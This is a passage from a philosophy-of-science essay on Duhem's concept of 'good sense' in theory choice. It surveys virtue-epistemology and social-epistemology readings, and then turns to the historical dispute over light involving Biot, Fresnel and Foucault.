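Ivanova supported her reading by noting that Duhem did not include good sense among the four operations physicists use to build a theory. They define and measure quantities, select hypotheses, develop them mathematically and compare the results with experiment. But a physicist would need good sense to select hypotheses, and by 1915 Duhem had given it a part in every step of an inquiry.

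Her account also has difficulty explaining why scientists chose well. She inferred from the later success of theories that good sense leads to the right choices. But if later success is the only sign of good sense, saying that scientists chose well because they had good sense means only that they chose well. An explanation would have to describe something the successful scientists did, or a trait they had, that distinguished them from the others.

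### Humility and the ideal scientist

Ivanova proposed that good sense is the set of virtues an ideal scientist would have, including impartiality, sobriety, rectitude, probity and courage. We form this ideal by starting with real scientists, leaving out some of their properties and adding others that they have only in part. No real person matches it, just as no real theory matches Duhem's perfect theory, but scientists can use it as a model.

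Kidd pointed out that this account of good sense is a form of responsibilist virtue epistemology. In his view, Ivanova's objection about truth applies only to reliabilists, who value a virtue because it helps people acquire justified true beliefs. Responsibilists care first about the inquirer's character, so Duhem could deny that physicists will ever have a perfect theory and still count as a responsibilist.

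Kidd sees intellectual humility, a responsibilist virtue, in Duhem's claim that a perfect theory "infinitely surpasses the scope of the human mind". He admits that it may look arrogant to tell all future physicists what they can never achieve, and he recalls Lord Kelvin's confident statement that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. He replies that humility means judging one's powers accurately, not having a low opinion of oneself, so a chess grandmaster can be humble and still know exactly how good she is.

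On this definition, however, nobody can tell whether Duhem was humble without knowing what human minds can achieve. Kelvin's statement looks arrogant now because people went on to build aeroplanes. If physicists one day produced a complete theory, Duhem's denial would look arrogant too.

Ivanova replied in the same year that Kidd had given no substantive argument that the distinction between the two kinds of virtue epistemology mattered here, that he had misread Duhem's general philosophy of science, and that good sense must be understood in its original context, theory choice. The last point is the most damaging, because Duhem's humility about perfect theories is an attitude to the limits of all physics. It would not have helped Leverrier decide whether to revise the assumed number of planets or the law of gravity. Both of Duhem's imagined physicists could claim to be humble, the cautious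 one because he defers to a theory that generations have built, and the bold one because he admits that the theory may be wrong.

Kidd's solution also has a drawback. Stump wanted the virtues to solve the problem of which theory to accept, but if responsibilists value good sense mainly as part of an admirable character, they can call it a virtue without implying that scientists who have it choose correctly. Kidd does not go quite that far, since he says the virtues help an inquiry succeed, but that claim needs evidence about results.

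### Whether evidence could decide without good sense

Fairweather thought that Ivanova had conceded more than she realised. If scientists with good sense regularly choose theories that later evidence supports, then good sense is reliable, and a reliable judge's verdict is itself evidence. For example, if two hypotheses seem equally likely, and a physicist has picked the eventual winner in four out of five similar disputes, his preference raises the probability of the one he picks from 50 to 80 per cent, provided he is equally accurate whichever hypothesis is true. If that hypothesis had started at only 10 per cent, his preference would raise it to about 31 per cent. Doctors use diagnostic tests in the same way, without waiting for the patient's recovery to confirm the result. The argument is valid, and anyone who accepts that a scientist has a good record must give his new verdict some weight,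 but the argument depends entirely on that record.

Fairweather also argues that good sense is necessary. If scientists did without it, they would keep every hypothesis under consideration and wait for evidence to decide. When an experiment favoured hypothesis H₁ over its rival H₂, supporters of H₂ could, by Duhem's argument, keep it by changing an auxiliary hypothesis, and they could do the same after each later failure. If each version of H₂ allowed two repairs after every failure, there would be 1,024 versions after ten failures. Fairweather concludes that no amount of evidence would leave only one theory. In his view, a scientist with good sense has to remove the rivals first, and only then can a successful prediction count decisively for the remaining theory. He calls this the hybrid reading, in which good sense gives a theory "uniqueness" by making it the only candidate, and new evidence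 gives it "fundamental epistemic standing", the support that a theory needs for acceptance.

Serna Ramírez, in *El bon sens de Duhem, objetividad y elección teórica*, a sceptical article in the Mexican journal *Theoría* (2021–22), objects that the argument uses Quine's thesis instead of Duhem's. When a prediction from a hypothesis H and its auxiliaries fails, it does not follow that some other set of auxiliaries, A′, exists such that H and A′ imply what did occur. Adolf Grünbaum had used this point to attack the "Duhem–Quine thesis", and Larry Laudan and Roger Ariew replied that Duhem never held the part Grünbaum attacked. On Laudan's reading, Duhem claimed only that a failed prediction does not conclusively refute H unless someone proves that no suitable A′ exists. Fairweather can still say that such a proof is hard to find, but a hypothesis that has not been conclusively refuted is not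 a serious rival if nobody has found a repair for it.

Serna Ramírez adds that Duhem wanted a theory to agree with the facts and also to yield predictions that would otherwise seem improbable, as Fresnel's theory of diffraction did when it won the French Academy's prize in 1819. Someone who alters H₂ after each experiment can make it fit past results but has predicted nothing. Novel predictions can therefore distinguish H₁ from a repaired H₂ even when both fit the facts.

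Fairweather argues that simplicity would not weed out the repaired versions of a theory, because if it could settle the matter after the second experiment, it could have settled it after the first, and there would never have been a problem. This overlooks the way repairs accumulate. A theory may be as attractive as its rival after one awkward correction but not after ten. Duhem describes this kind of gradual decline with his image of worm-eaten columns in a tottering building. *Duhemian good sense and agent reliabilism* contains a related criticism, that underdetermination can be temporary and later evidence might single out one theory, however small the chance.

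One could also accept Fairweather's premise without finding it worrying. Serna Ramírez asks what would be wrong with a process of revision that never stopped. Engineers and governments need answers by a certain date, but he thinks this urgency has no bearing on what is justified and can get in the way of calm deliberation. Scientists do have to decide how to spend their time, but they can do so without believing the theory they work on. Shaw, in *Duhem on Good Sense and Theory Pursuit*, takes the more radical position that good sense is irrelevant to theory choice.

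The hybrid reading also has an internal problem. Fairweather says that uniqueness cannot make a theory more likely to be true, because the theory would then have had more evidence than its rivals and there would have been no tie to break. But a few pages earlier he argues that a reliable judge's choice of a theory is evidence for it. If the choice is evidence, good sense breaks the tie in the ordinary way, by adding a reason to believe one side. If it is not, a coin toss would work as well, since it also leaves exactly one candidate. Fairweather would answer that the tie must be broken appropriately, but he also says that good sense sets the standard of what is appropriate, so the difference between good sense and a coin toss remains unexplained.

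### A thesis that explains and a quality that justifies

Sindhuja Bhakthavatsalam returned to Ivanova's distinction in 2017, calling it a category mistake to conclude that good sense does not justify choices because Duhem used it to explain them. Duhem's thesis that physicists follow good sense explains their choices of theory, but the good sense it describes can also be the physicists' justification for those choices. For example, a historian may explain why a captain believed that land was near by saying that he had read his chart correctly. The chart reading that the historian cites to explain the belief also justified the captain in holding it.

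This removes Ivanova's inference but does not establish the opposite conclusion. The historian might instead have discovered that the captain believed it because of a dream, and the explanation would have been just as good. To show that good sense is more like the chart than the dream, Bhakthavatsalam turns to Duhem's descriptions of it. In the 1915 lectures, Duhem imagines Pasteur testing whether a substance kills rabbits. One inoculated rabbit survives, or one untreated rabbit dies. Either event could be an accident, so Pasteur need not give up his idea at once, but he has to judge whether the failures are serious. Duhem compares this to a trial in which some evidence supports conviction and some does not, and he says that good sense gives its verdict only after it has "weighed the pros and cons with mature consideration".

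Bhakthavatsalam finds Greco's agent reliabilism in such passages. Duhem thinks good sense is partly a natural gift and partly the result of training, especially in the history of physics, and what Greco calls cognitive character likewise combines natural faculties with acquired habits. Duhem says that Hans Christian Oersted, who contributed to electrodynamics, had a mind prepared to receive and develop a new hypothesis. This also answers the worry about the woman with the lesion, because Pasteur's judgement about his rabbits comes from experience of experiments and how they go wrong, and he could give many of his reasons, if not all.

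To account for Duhem's emphasis on experiment, she suggests that he wrote in two roles. As a physicist he recognised no justification except experiment, and as a philosopher looking at physics from outside he trusted good sense. She based this partly on the mistranslated phrase "justifiable only by experiment". In the French, the physicist's methods only have to answer to experiment, and a method can have good reasons behind it before it does so. The two roles may therefore be unnecessary, at least for explaining that passage. Her account of novel prediction does not depend on them. On that account, a successful prediction adds support to a choice that already had some justification. A belief can be justified without being knowledge, since a person who carefully judges a coiled rope to be a snake may have grounds for the belief but does not know it, because it is false.

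The weak point in Bhakthavatsalam's argument is reliability. Greco drew on Ernest Sosa's view that intellectual virtues have justification because they contribute to reaching the truth, and that particular beliefs inherit this justification from them. Bhakthavatsalam says that good sense has justification because it is in its nature to weigh pros and cons with mature consideration. But a jury can deliberate carefully and still convict the wrong person. Her reasoning is reliabilist, yet she doesn't say how often good sense reaches the truth.

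She also draws a parallel with the problem of induction. Greco argues, following David Hume, that no logical relation connects evidence with beliefs about the world, so people can have knowledge only if their ways of forming beliefs are actually reliable. Similarly, she says, physics can approach a natural classification only if physicists use good sense. Both claims state a condition for something we want, but wanting it does not show that the condition is met. She concedes that physicists cannot independently check whether a theory is approaching a natural classification, the way someone can check whether a rope is a snake, and that Duhem did not think even novel predictions guaranteed this. A reliabilist who wanted to measure good sense would therefore have to count something observable, such as successful predictions, instead of progress toward a natural classification.

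### Good sense as a kind of inference

Aguilar Sandoval's *Pierre Duhem on Induction and Inference in Scientific Discovery* (2025) offers another way to understand good sense, although its subject is Duhem's use of induction, by which he meant generalising from observed cases. It finds two levels in Duhem's physics. Experimenters reach experimental laws by induction, as François-Marie Raoult did in his work on solutions, but they cannot reach the hypotheses of a theory that way. Newton claimed to have derived universal gravitation from Kepler's laws, but an induction from those laws would cover only the orbits of planets, while gravitation covers everything that has mass. Universal gravitation even contradicts Kepler's laws, since the planets also attract one another and so depart from perfect ellipses.

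Something other than induction must therefore lead physicists to hypotheses, and Aguilar Sandoval thinks Duhem called it good sense. He compares it to what the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called hypothesis or abduction. In an abduction, someone meets a surprising fact, notices that it would be unsurprising if a certain supposition were true, and adopts the supposition. Peirce, like Duhem, attached moral conditions to this reasoning and insisted on honestly recording failed predictions as well as successful ones. On this interpretation, Duhem stressed honesty and impartiality because the inference has no explicit rules and is therefore hard to distinguish from mere preference.

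Reading good sense as abduction accounts for Duhem's moral language without making character the source of justification. On this reading, the virtues are precautions, and others can judge the inference by its grounds. Aguilar Sandoval says that more work is needed to show that this reading is better than its competitors. One obstacle is that Duhem's physicist, in the 1906 section, has to decide which of several assumptions to give up, and abduction is better suited to suggesting alternatives than to choosing among them. For example, Leverrier's inferences to Neptune and to Vulcan both have the form that Peirce described, but only Neptune turned out to exist.

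### Recognising good sense before the outcome

In 2010 Ivanova had raised the most serious difficulty for all these readings. If two scientists respond to the same failed prediction in opposite ways and each claims to have good sense, no observation or explicit method can show which of them has it. She proposed that later evidence would settle the question. Fairweather accepts that a defender of the virtues could use this test but notes that it comes too late, because on his account one of the two must have good sense before the new evidence arrives. He calls this a real difficulty for anyone who treats good sense as a virtue, and he does not claim to have solved it.

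The same difficulty affects the claim that good sense is reliable. If every scientist in a hundred two-sided disputes picked a side by tossing a coin, and a historian then said that the winners had good sense, good sense would have a perfect record. To compile a useful record, someone would have to identify who had good sense, and on what grounds, before anyone knew the result, and then compare their choices with those of equally well-informed colleagues who lacked it.

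None of the arguments in this exchange rests on a record of whether scientists with good sense tend to choose the right hypothesis. Stump relies on Duhem's claim that scientific debates end, but a debate can end with the wrong answer. Fairweather calls the reliability of good sense an "interesting empirical claim" and assumes it for the sake of discussion. Kidd mentions studies by Robert Roberts and Jay Wood of the virtues and vices of Jane Goodall, James Watson and Francis Crick, and Rosalind Franklin, but these scientists' results were famous long before anyone assessed their characters. Bhakthavatsalam quotes Duhem on good sense, which is evidence only of what Duhem believed.

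Even a proper record of good sense could mislead, as Fairweather notes in a footnote. Had scientists chosen the other theory, they might have adjusted its auxiliary hypotheses to fit the later evidence, and it might have become the established one. Good sense would then have had an excellent record whichever theory they chose. Fairweather sets this possibility aside for his discussion. It is more plausible for some successes than for others. Scientists can make a theory fit many known facts over decades of work, but their work could not have affected whether Neptune was where Leverrier predicted. A record would therefore be stronger evidence if it counted only predictions that could easily have failed.

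The remaining option is to recognise the virtues themselves, without looking at results. Some of them show in conduct. Colleagues can see whether a physicist reports the experiments that went against him, whether he forgives in his own theory what he condemns in another's, and whether his income or reputation depends on the answer. These are signs of probity and impartiality, and an observer could note them while a dispute was still open. But the observer could not tell from them which hypothesis to give up, because both sides may include honest and fair-minded people, as Poincaré and some of those who sided with Wiener may well have been.

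Courage and sobriety are closer to the decision, since courage might lead a physicist to overturn a theory and sobriety to keep it. They are also much harder to identify in advance. A physicist who overturns a theory is courageous if it deserved to fall and rash if it did not, and one who keeps repairing it is either tenacious or stubborn. Serna Ramírez makes this point with the sociologist Robert Merton's phrase "moral alchemy", which describes how a virtue in one person is treated as a vice in another. One scientific community can admire the rescue of a theory while another condemns it, because they have different ideas of how science should change. He takes as his motto La Rochefoucauld's remark that we hardly find anyone sensible except the people who agree with us.

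When two groups disagree about a rescue, one of them may still be right, but a group's praise is poor evidence of good sense because it may follow from the group's opinion of the theory. Serna Ramírez also cites the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who argued from social psychology that people's behaviour depends on their situations and how they see them, and that there is no evidence that people differ in character traits. If that were true in general, agent reliabilism would apply to no one, since it requires stable dispositions. The objection to agent reliabilism needs only the weaker claim that one person, with no evident change of character, can judge well in one case and badly in the next.

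Leverrier is the obvious example, since he explained anomalies in the orbits of both Uranus and Mercury by positing an unseen planet. An agent reliabilist would probably say that he had as much justification for Vulcan as for Neptune, or even more, since his method had by then succeeded once. That is reasonable, but it means that good sense can justify a mistake, and someone who wants to know which assumption is false needs to know how often that happens. A historian who judges good sense by results must say that Leverrier had it about Uranus and lacked it about Mercury, even if he acted the same way both times.

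## Readings that place good sense in the scientific community

Duhem told physicists to sharpen the good sense "within themselves", but he also thought that good sense ends scientific quarrels, which involve more than one person. Two recent readings start from these quarrels. One holds that good sense helps a scientific community agree sooner, and the other that it helps the community judge when to stop working on a theory. Both might avoid the main difficulty with treating good sense as an individual virtue, which is that nobody can tell which of two honest opponents has it until the dispute is over.

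### Good sense as a way to agree sooner

Duhem said that physicists who make their good sense more lucid speed up scientific progress. Ivanova and Paternotte (2012), in *Theory Choice, Good Sense and Social Consensus*, found that no existing account of good sense explained this. Impartiality might even seem to slow progress, since a scientist biased towards the better theory will adopt it sooner than an impartial one.

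Ivanova and Paternotte's solution is to look at scientists as a group. Passions and interests vary from person to person, so they push opinions apart. One physicist is fond of a theory because he invented it, and another dislikes it because he dislikes the inventor. Impartial scientists will still disagree, since no formula settles how to weigh simplicity against unity, but their opinions begin closer together. Ivanova and Paternotte then appeal to theorems in probability theory. Under certain conditions, people who start with different opinions and learn the same evidence come arbitrarily close to agreement, and they do so sooner if they start closer together. On this account, impartiality is valuable because it reduces the spread of opinion.

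Suppose each new experiment doubles the odds in favour of a theory. A scientist who starts by giving the theory a 50 per cent chance will pass 95 per cent after five experiments. One who starts at 10 per cent needs eight, and one who starts at 1 per cent needs eleven. If the community counts a question as settled only when everyone has passed 95 per cent, a single member who starts at 1 per cent can delay agreement from the fifth experiment to the eleventh.

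Ivanova and Paternotte see this speed as the benefit of good sense and do not claim that good sense leads to the truth. They found no account, including their own, that explained why good sense should be reliable. Agreement on a theory does not confirm it, since a group whose members all start out 95 per cent confident in a false theory will agree at once. They also reject Duhem's assurance that good sense always favours one side in the end. That would mean evidence will always single out one theory, yet physicists still disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics. When the evidence conflicts, scientists may agree only that they cannot decide.

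The argument depends on scientists' interests differing from person to person. If the members of a profession share an employer, a teacher or a wartime loyalty, their biases favor the same conclusion and hasten agreement, so shared prejudice rather than good sense would decide which hypothesis they abandon.

Shared evidence can also drive opinions apart when the dispute is about which assumption to blame. Two physicists may be equally confident in a hypothesis before a prediction fails, but the one who trusts the auxiliary hypotheses more will then lose more confidence in that hypothesis. This can happen even if neither is biased, so removing vanity and self-interest would not prevent it. Later tests of the auxiliaries may bring the two back into agreement.

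Ivanova and Paternotte spend most of their defence on a different objection, that science needs variety. The philosopher David Hull argued that scientists need not be impartial about their own work because their rivals will criticise it. Others have argued that a community does better when its members work on different theories. Ivanova and Paternotte reply that these arguments are about what scientists work on, while theirs is about what scientists believe. A whole community can agree on which available theory is best while some members develop another. They admit that it would threaten their account if someone showed that differences in belief also help science.

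### Pursuit, acceptance and abandonment

Pursuing a theory means working on it, accepting it means believing it or taking it as established, and abandoning it means stopping work on it. Poincaré leaned towards Fresnel's theory of light but calculated what Neumann's theory implied for silver mirrors, so he pursued it for a time without accepting it.

Shaw thinks most commentators on Duhem have blurred these attitudes. Duhem discussed good sense under a heading that describes it as the judge of hypotheses "which ought to be abandoned", and Shaw takes this literally. In his reading, scientists use good sense to decide when to stop pursuing a theory, not which theory to accept or take up.

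He reaches this conclusion partly by elimination. Duhem let physicists work with any hypotheses that meet certain logical conditions, so they don't need good sense to choose what to pursue. They don't use good sense to decide what to accept either, because Duhem expected further research to settle which theory comes closest to a natural classification, and he denied that refuting one theory establishes its rival. But physicists can always try another repair, so logic never forces them to stop pursuing a theory, and without something else to end pursuit, no theory would ever leave physics.

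Abandoning a hypothesis also involves choosing what to pursue instead. Duhem expected an inadequate hypothesis to be replaced by a more fruitful one, and Shaw infers that scientists who stop working on a theory should put more effort into its promising rival. He adds in a note that the research money could also go to public housing.

Shaw credits the philosopher Imre Lakatos with describing this reading in passing in 1971 and says that nobody had since developed it in detail. In 1970, Lakatos had complained that good sense left "much to taste and fashion".

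In Shaw's account, scientists inform their good sense by studying the history of their subject. For Duhem, theories evolve over centuries. Kepler and Galileo, for example, thought they were discovering the nature of things, and unknowingly prepared the way for Newton. A theory's history shows students which problems it was meant to solve, which tests it has failed and how its defenders responded. Without that history, they cannot tell whether the latest repair is the first or the tenth. History also discourages dogmatism, since it is full of theories that once seemed final. Shaw accepts that by this standard many scientists today lack good sense, because few disciplines teach their history in any depth. He offers no evidence that scientists who know the history choose better moments to stop repairing a theory.

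While a theory is young, Shaw says, good sense is divided. Competent people disagree about the theory's prospects, and none of them can claim that good sense is on his side alone. Good sense becomes a reason to abandon the theory only when three conditions hold:

- scientists have pursued the theory long enough to judge where it is heading;
- enough of them agree that it is time to stop;
- those who agree have had the right historical education.

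When all three hold, the community's verdict amounts to a refutation.

Shaw contrasts this with Ivanova and Paternotte, and attributes to them the view that good sense tells a scientist to back whichever theory she expects the majority to choose. They considered that view but rejected it because it would disconnect the choice from the evidence. The actual disagreement is that Ivanova and Paternotte think good sense helps to produce agreement, whereas Shaw thinks agreement forms as a theory's prospects become clear, and good sense has authority only after that.

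### What a scientist can use before others agree

If good sense counts only after the community agrees, a scientist in the middle of a dispute has little to guide her. Logic rules out contradictions, but otherwise she may work on whatever she likes. The community also cannot reach agreement if everyone waits for it. If ten physicists each resolve to drop a theory only once most of the others have, none of them ever will. Someone has to drop it first, for reasons that seem good at the time, so individual judgement must carry some weight before there is a consensus.

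A consensus can still show that those individual judgements were sound, if the scientists made them separately. Suppose eleven physicists each have a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly whether to abandon a theory. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. If ten of them follow the eleventh, the unanimous verdict will be right only 60 per cent of the time, and an outsider who sees all eleven agree may not know whether they judged independently. If they judge independently but each has only a 40 per cent chance of being correct, the majority will be right only about 25 per cent of the time.

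Shaw leaves open whether communities do stop pursuing a theory at the right time. He notes that the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang thinks chemists gave up too early on the phlogiston theory, which held that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. If Chang is right, a trained community could meet all three of Shaw's conditions and still be mistaken. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend went further and argued that there can be no rational limit to pursuing a theory.

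### Dividing the work

What a scientist should work on also depends on what her colleagues are doing. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asks whether scientists who each follow the evidence might do worse as a group than scientists with baser motives. He imagines that one morning in 1787 the phlogiston theory was slightly better supported than Lavoisier's new chemistry, by 0.51 to 0.49, and that at noon an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, the whole profession would have changed sides as soon as the news spread. With the evidence so evenly balanced, anyone directing chemistry would have wanted people working on both theories.

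A community can gain by dividing its effort, as an example with invented numbers shows. A prediction has failed, and exactly one of two repairs will succeed. The first has a 0.7 chance of success and the second 0.3, and each needs three scientists to complete. If all ten scientists in the community work on the first, their chance of success is 0.7. If seven work on the first and three on the second, they complete both and are sure to succeed. All ten can accept the same estimates of these chances, so they can divide the work and still have the agreement in belief that Ivanova and Paternotte value.

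Dividing the work also protects a community against bad judgement. Suppose the scientists had mixed up the two repairs' chances of success. If all ten worked on the supposed favourite, their chance of success would be 0.3, but if they divided, they would still be sure to succeed. They would need good judgement more if they were short of people. For example, if each repair needed six workers, the ten could complete only one and would have to choose which.

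Someone has to work on the less likely repair, and Kitcher doubts that the distinction between belief and pursuit is enough to explain why anyone would. A scientist who wants to hold true beliefs herself has reason to work on the theory most likely to be true, since work on a false theory tends to produce more falsehood. To choose the less likely one, she needs a reason that involves other people. She might care more about the community's success than her own, but Kitcher shows that ambition can also give her a reason.

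Suppose the team with the right repair wins a prize, and each member has an equal chance of receiving it. With seven people on the first repair and three on the second, everyone has a 0.1 chance of the prize. Anyone who moved to the second repair would cut his chance to 0.075, and anyone who moved to the first would cut it to 0.0875, so nobody has a reason to move. But if all ten start on the first repair, each has a 0.07 chance, and anyone who moved alone would have none, because one person cannot complete the second repair. Three people would have to move together, which Kitcher notes can happen when the head of a laboratory changes direction and the students follow.

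In Kitcher's models, a desire for fame can spread scientists across rival theories better than a pure concern for the evidence, and he suggests that stubbornness or national loyalty might sometimes do the same. A physicist who overrates his own theory may give it a thorough trial when his impartial colleagues would not. This is awkward for Duhem, who thought that vanity delays reform.

Kitcher's models also indicate when a community should stop dividing its effort. Suppose two rival theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂, which add up to one, and q₁ is the larger. If everyone works on the more probable theory, the community gains u₁ if that theory is true and loses u₁ if it is false, so its expected gain is (q₁ − q₂)u₁. If the community divides its people so that both theories get a proper trial, its expected gain is pu₂, where p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its difficulties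 when enough people work on it, and u₂ is the smaller value of settling the question this way. Dividing is better as long as pu₂ is greater than (q₁ − q₂)u₁. If p is 0.8 and u₂ is 0.6u₁, the community should keep both theories going until q₁ reaches 0.74.

This is a rule for abandoning a theory, which Duhem said logic could not supply. But somebody has to estimate its probabilities and values, and physicists who disagree about abandoning a theory will usually disagree about those estimates too.

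Kitcher reached this rule by assuming that only a true theory can overcome all its difficulties. Duhem's problem arises because an ingenious physicist may repair a false theory too, and Kitcher concedes that a more realistic model would have to allow for this. In the example with two repairs, suppose that a team working on the wrong repair has a 20 per cent chance of producing something that looks like success. If all ten scientists work on the favourite, there is a 6 per cent chance that they will adopt a false repair with no rival to make them doubt it. If they divide, there is a 20 per cent chance that both teams will claim success. The community would then have to judge between them, and Duhem thought physicists needed good sense for this kind of judgement.

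### When a community agrees too soon

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) shows how researchers can lose a good idea by sharing all their results. In his example, four medical researchers compare a new treatment with a familiar one. They give the new treatment a 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 chance of being better, and each uses the treatment she thinks superior, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but each trial of it has a 0.4 chance of suggesting the opposite, so there is a 0.16 chance that both do.

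If all four hear both results, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They all now prefer the old treatment and wrongly agree to abandon the new one. Work on the old treatment yields no information about the new one, so nobody discovers the mistake. If the most hopeful researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have been 0.56 and she would have run another trial. Shaw could reply that two trials are too few for a mature judgement, but he does not say how many would be enough.

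Zollman also simulated groups in which each researcher saw the results of only some of the others. Groups in which everyone saw everything agreed fastest, but they settled on the better treatment less often than groups in which the researchers formed a ring and each saw only her two neighbours' results. A run of unlucky results reached everyone at once in the fully connected groups, but only a few researchers in the rings. This counts against treating fast agreement as a gain in itself.

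Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that a group can also keep pursuing rival options if its members start with different, extreme opinions, which are hard to shift. This looks like the result that Ivanova and Paternotte said would threaten their account. They could answer that differences in belief help here only because each researcher works on whatever she thinks best, and that researchers who agreed to divide the work would not need to differ in belief.

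Scientists eventually have to stop pursuing different theories, however. In Zollman's simulations, researchers with extreme opinions and limited communication stayed divided indefinitely. According to *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023), the mechanisms that keep scientists working on different theories can do harm if they prevent a community from settling quickly on a successful one.

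The advantage of limited communication is also sensitive to the simulation's settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated Zollman's simulations with many more settings. Zollman had made the two options almost equal, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. At those rates, a batch of 1,000 trials of the better option will have fewer than 500 successes nearly half the time. If the better option succeeds at a rate of 0.6, that almost never happens, so few misleading results spread.

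Rosenstock and colleagues found that sparse networks helped only when there were few researchers, the batches of data were small and the options were nearly equal. In easier conditions, limiting communication only slowed the group down, so a community can be both fast and accurate when the evidence is clear. Long scientific disputes may be closer to the difficult cases, but they warn against applying the result to a real community without good reason to think it meets those conditions.

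Zollman's researchers also differ from Duhem's physicists because they all agree on what each result means. If the most hopeful of the four had blamed her colleague's bad result on an impure batch of the drug, her estimate would have stayed at 0.56, as if she had never heard of the result, and she would have gone on testing a treatment that was in fact better. If the treatment had been worse, the same excuse would have led her to give it to more patients.

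## The historical evidence: Biot on light and Duhem's own verdicts

Duhem took his main example of good sense from the dispute among French physicists in the 1810s and 1820s over what their experiments showed about light. He held that Jean-Baptiste Biot was right to give up the emission theory, which treats light as particles, after Léon Foucault's experiment of 1850. Historians have studied Biot closely enough to test parts of this account. Duhem also took sides in several disputes that physicists have since settled, so we can check how often his own good sense was right.

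### The speed of light in water

In the emission theory, which Newton, Laplace and Biot held, luminous bodies throw out tiny particles at great speed. Water attracts these particles strongly, but only when they are very close to its surface. The pull is at right angles to the surface, so it changes a particle's speed in that direction and leaves its speed along the surface alone. Let v₁ be the particle's speed in air and v₂ its speed in water, and let i and r be the angles that its path makes with the perpendicular in air and in water. Since the speed along the surface stays the same, v₁ sin i = v₂ sin r, and therefore:

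v₂ / v₁ = sin i / sin r

The right-hand side is the refractive index, about 4/3 for water, so light should travel about a third faster in water than in air.

In the wave theory, the crests in the air and the crests in the water have to meet along the surface. Slower waves have crests closer together, so a ray bends towards the perpendicular when it slows down. This inverts the formula to v₁ / v₂ = sin i / sin r, so light should travel a quarter slower in water. If its speed in air is 300,000 kilometres per second, the emission theory gives 400,000 in water and the wave theory 225,000.

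François Arago, an astronomer and physicist who had once worked with Biot, proposed in 1838 to settle the argument by comparing the two speeds, according to a history of the question published by the Académie des sciences. Nobody needed to measure either speed exactly. Over a path of six metres, light takes 20 billionths of a second in air, and in water it would take either 15 or about 27, depending on which theory was right. Arago wanted to reflect the light off a spinning mirror, which would turn a little further during the longer journey. This was nearly impossible to carry out because the image would appear only for an instant, in an unpredictable place. Foucault added a fixed concave mirror that returned the light to form a steady image. He saw a colourless spot from light that had crossed air and a greenish one from light that had crossed water, and the position of the greenish spot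 showed that light was slower in water. Hippolyte Fizeau confirmed the result seven weeks later.

Duhem thought physicists could have rescued the emission theory. They might have started with the derivation above, which treats a particle's momentum as its speed multiplied by a constant mass. If particles could gain momentum while losing speed, the same argument would give both the right refraction and slower light in water. But the mechanics of 1850 did not allow such particles, so this rescue would have meant giving up the laws that made the emission theory attractive to Biot. Physicists did bring back particles of light in the twentieth century, in a theory that also kept the interference of waves.

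### How Biot defended the emission theory

Biot was a follower of Laplace, who hoped to explain physical phenomena on earth as he had explained the motions of the planets, by forces acting between particles of matter. Leclercq (2008), in *Jean-Baptiste Biot (1774-1862) et la théorie corpusculaire de la lumière*, argues that Biot and Fresnel disagreed less about the nature of light than about how to do science. Biot wanted precise measurements, then a formula that covered them, then a proof that the formula followed from the laws of mechanics. He thought this proof protected physicists from speculation, and he could be confident in it only if light consisted of moving bodies.

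Biot's main subject was polarised light. In 1808 Étienne-Louis Malus discovered that reflection can polarise light, and he derived the basic law of polarisation from a particle model. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Jean Baptiste Biot* (2008), this work greatly encouraged supporters of the emission theory. Three years later Arago found that certain crystals split polarised white light into two beams of different colours. Biot measured eleven plates of gypsum, from 0.087 to 0.345 millimetres thick, and showed that their colours came in the same order as those Newton had seen in thin films of air, at proportional thicknesses. He saw no colours in plates thicker than 0.45 millimetres.

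Biot explained the colours with a theory he called mobile polarisation. Each particle of light has an axis. At a certain depth in the crystal, the particle begins to swing about its centre of gravity, carrying its axis from one side of the crystal's axis to the other. The time a swing takes depends on the particle's colour. When the particle leaves the crystal, its axis stays fixed. Suppose red particles make a full swing, there and back, every 30 thousandths of a millimetre and blue ones every 20. In a plate 30 thousandths thick, the red particles come out with their axes where they started, while the blue ones, after one and a half full swings, come out at the opposite extreme. A second crystal will then separate the colours.

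This theory gave accurate colours for single plates, and Fresnel acknowledged that it was simple for such cases. Leclercq considers its great weakness to be Biot's assumption that the particles stop swinging once a plate is thick enough. Biot needed this assumption because thick plates give two white beams, but he never explained why the particles would stop. John Herschel, an English astronomer who surveyed both theories in the late 1820s, objected that a thin plate would have to act on light differently from a thick one, with no known boundary or gradual change between them.

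Mica also caused trouble, because its colours changed in an unusual way when Biot tilted the plate. He supposed that mica had a second axis, at right angles to the plate, and that the two axes acted on light with strengths in the ratio 677 to 100. He made this assumption to save his theory, but he also tested it independently. He combined two plates of ordinary crystals so that their axes were arranged like the two in mica, and they produced the same colours. Then in 1818 the Scottish physicist David Brewster examined 165 substances and found that many crystals have two axes. So mica was no exception, but gypsum, which Biot had used to establish his laws, also had two axes, and Biot had counted only one.

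In his impressive reply of 1819, Biot extended Malus's theory of double refraction, the splitting of a ray in two by a crystal, to crystals with two axes. He predicted the paths of the rays through topaz as precisely as his apparatus could measure them, but he used only two refractive indices. Fresnel's theory required a third, and in 1821 he looked for it and found it by making beams interfere. Biot's instruments were very accurate, but he had designed them to measure the quantities in his own theory, and the effect of a third index was too small for them to detect.

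Fresnel also faced Duhem's problem. He calculated the colours that two crossed crystal plates should produce, and his answer disagreed with Biot's published observations. Biot's reputation was so high that Fresnel began to doubt the principle of interference, on which his whole theory rested. He then repeated the experiment and found that Biot had missed part of the phenomenon, so the false assumption was that Biot's report was complete. Fresnel could discover this without a special faculty by checking the report in his own laboratory, and he had a reason to do so before giving up a principle that had already explained a good deal.

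### What a fair judge could have said in the 1820s

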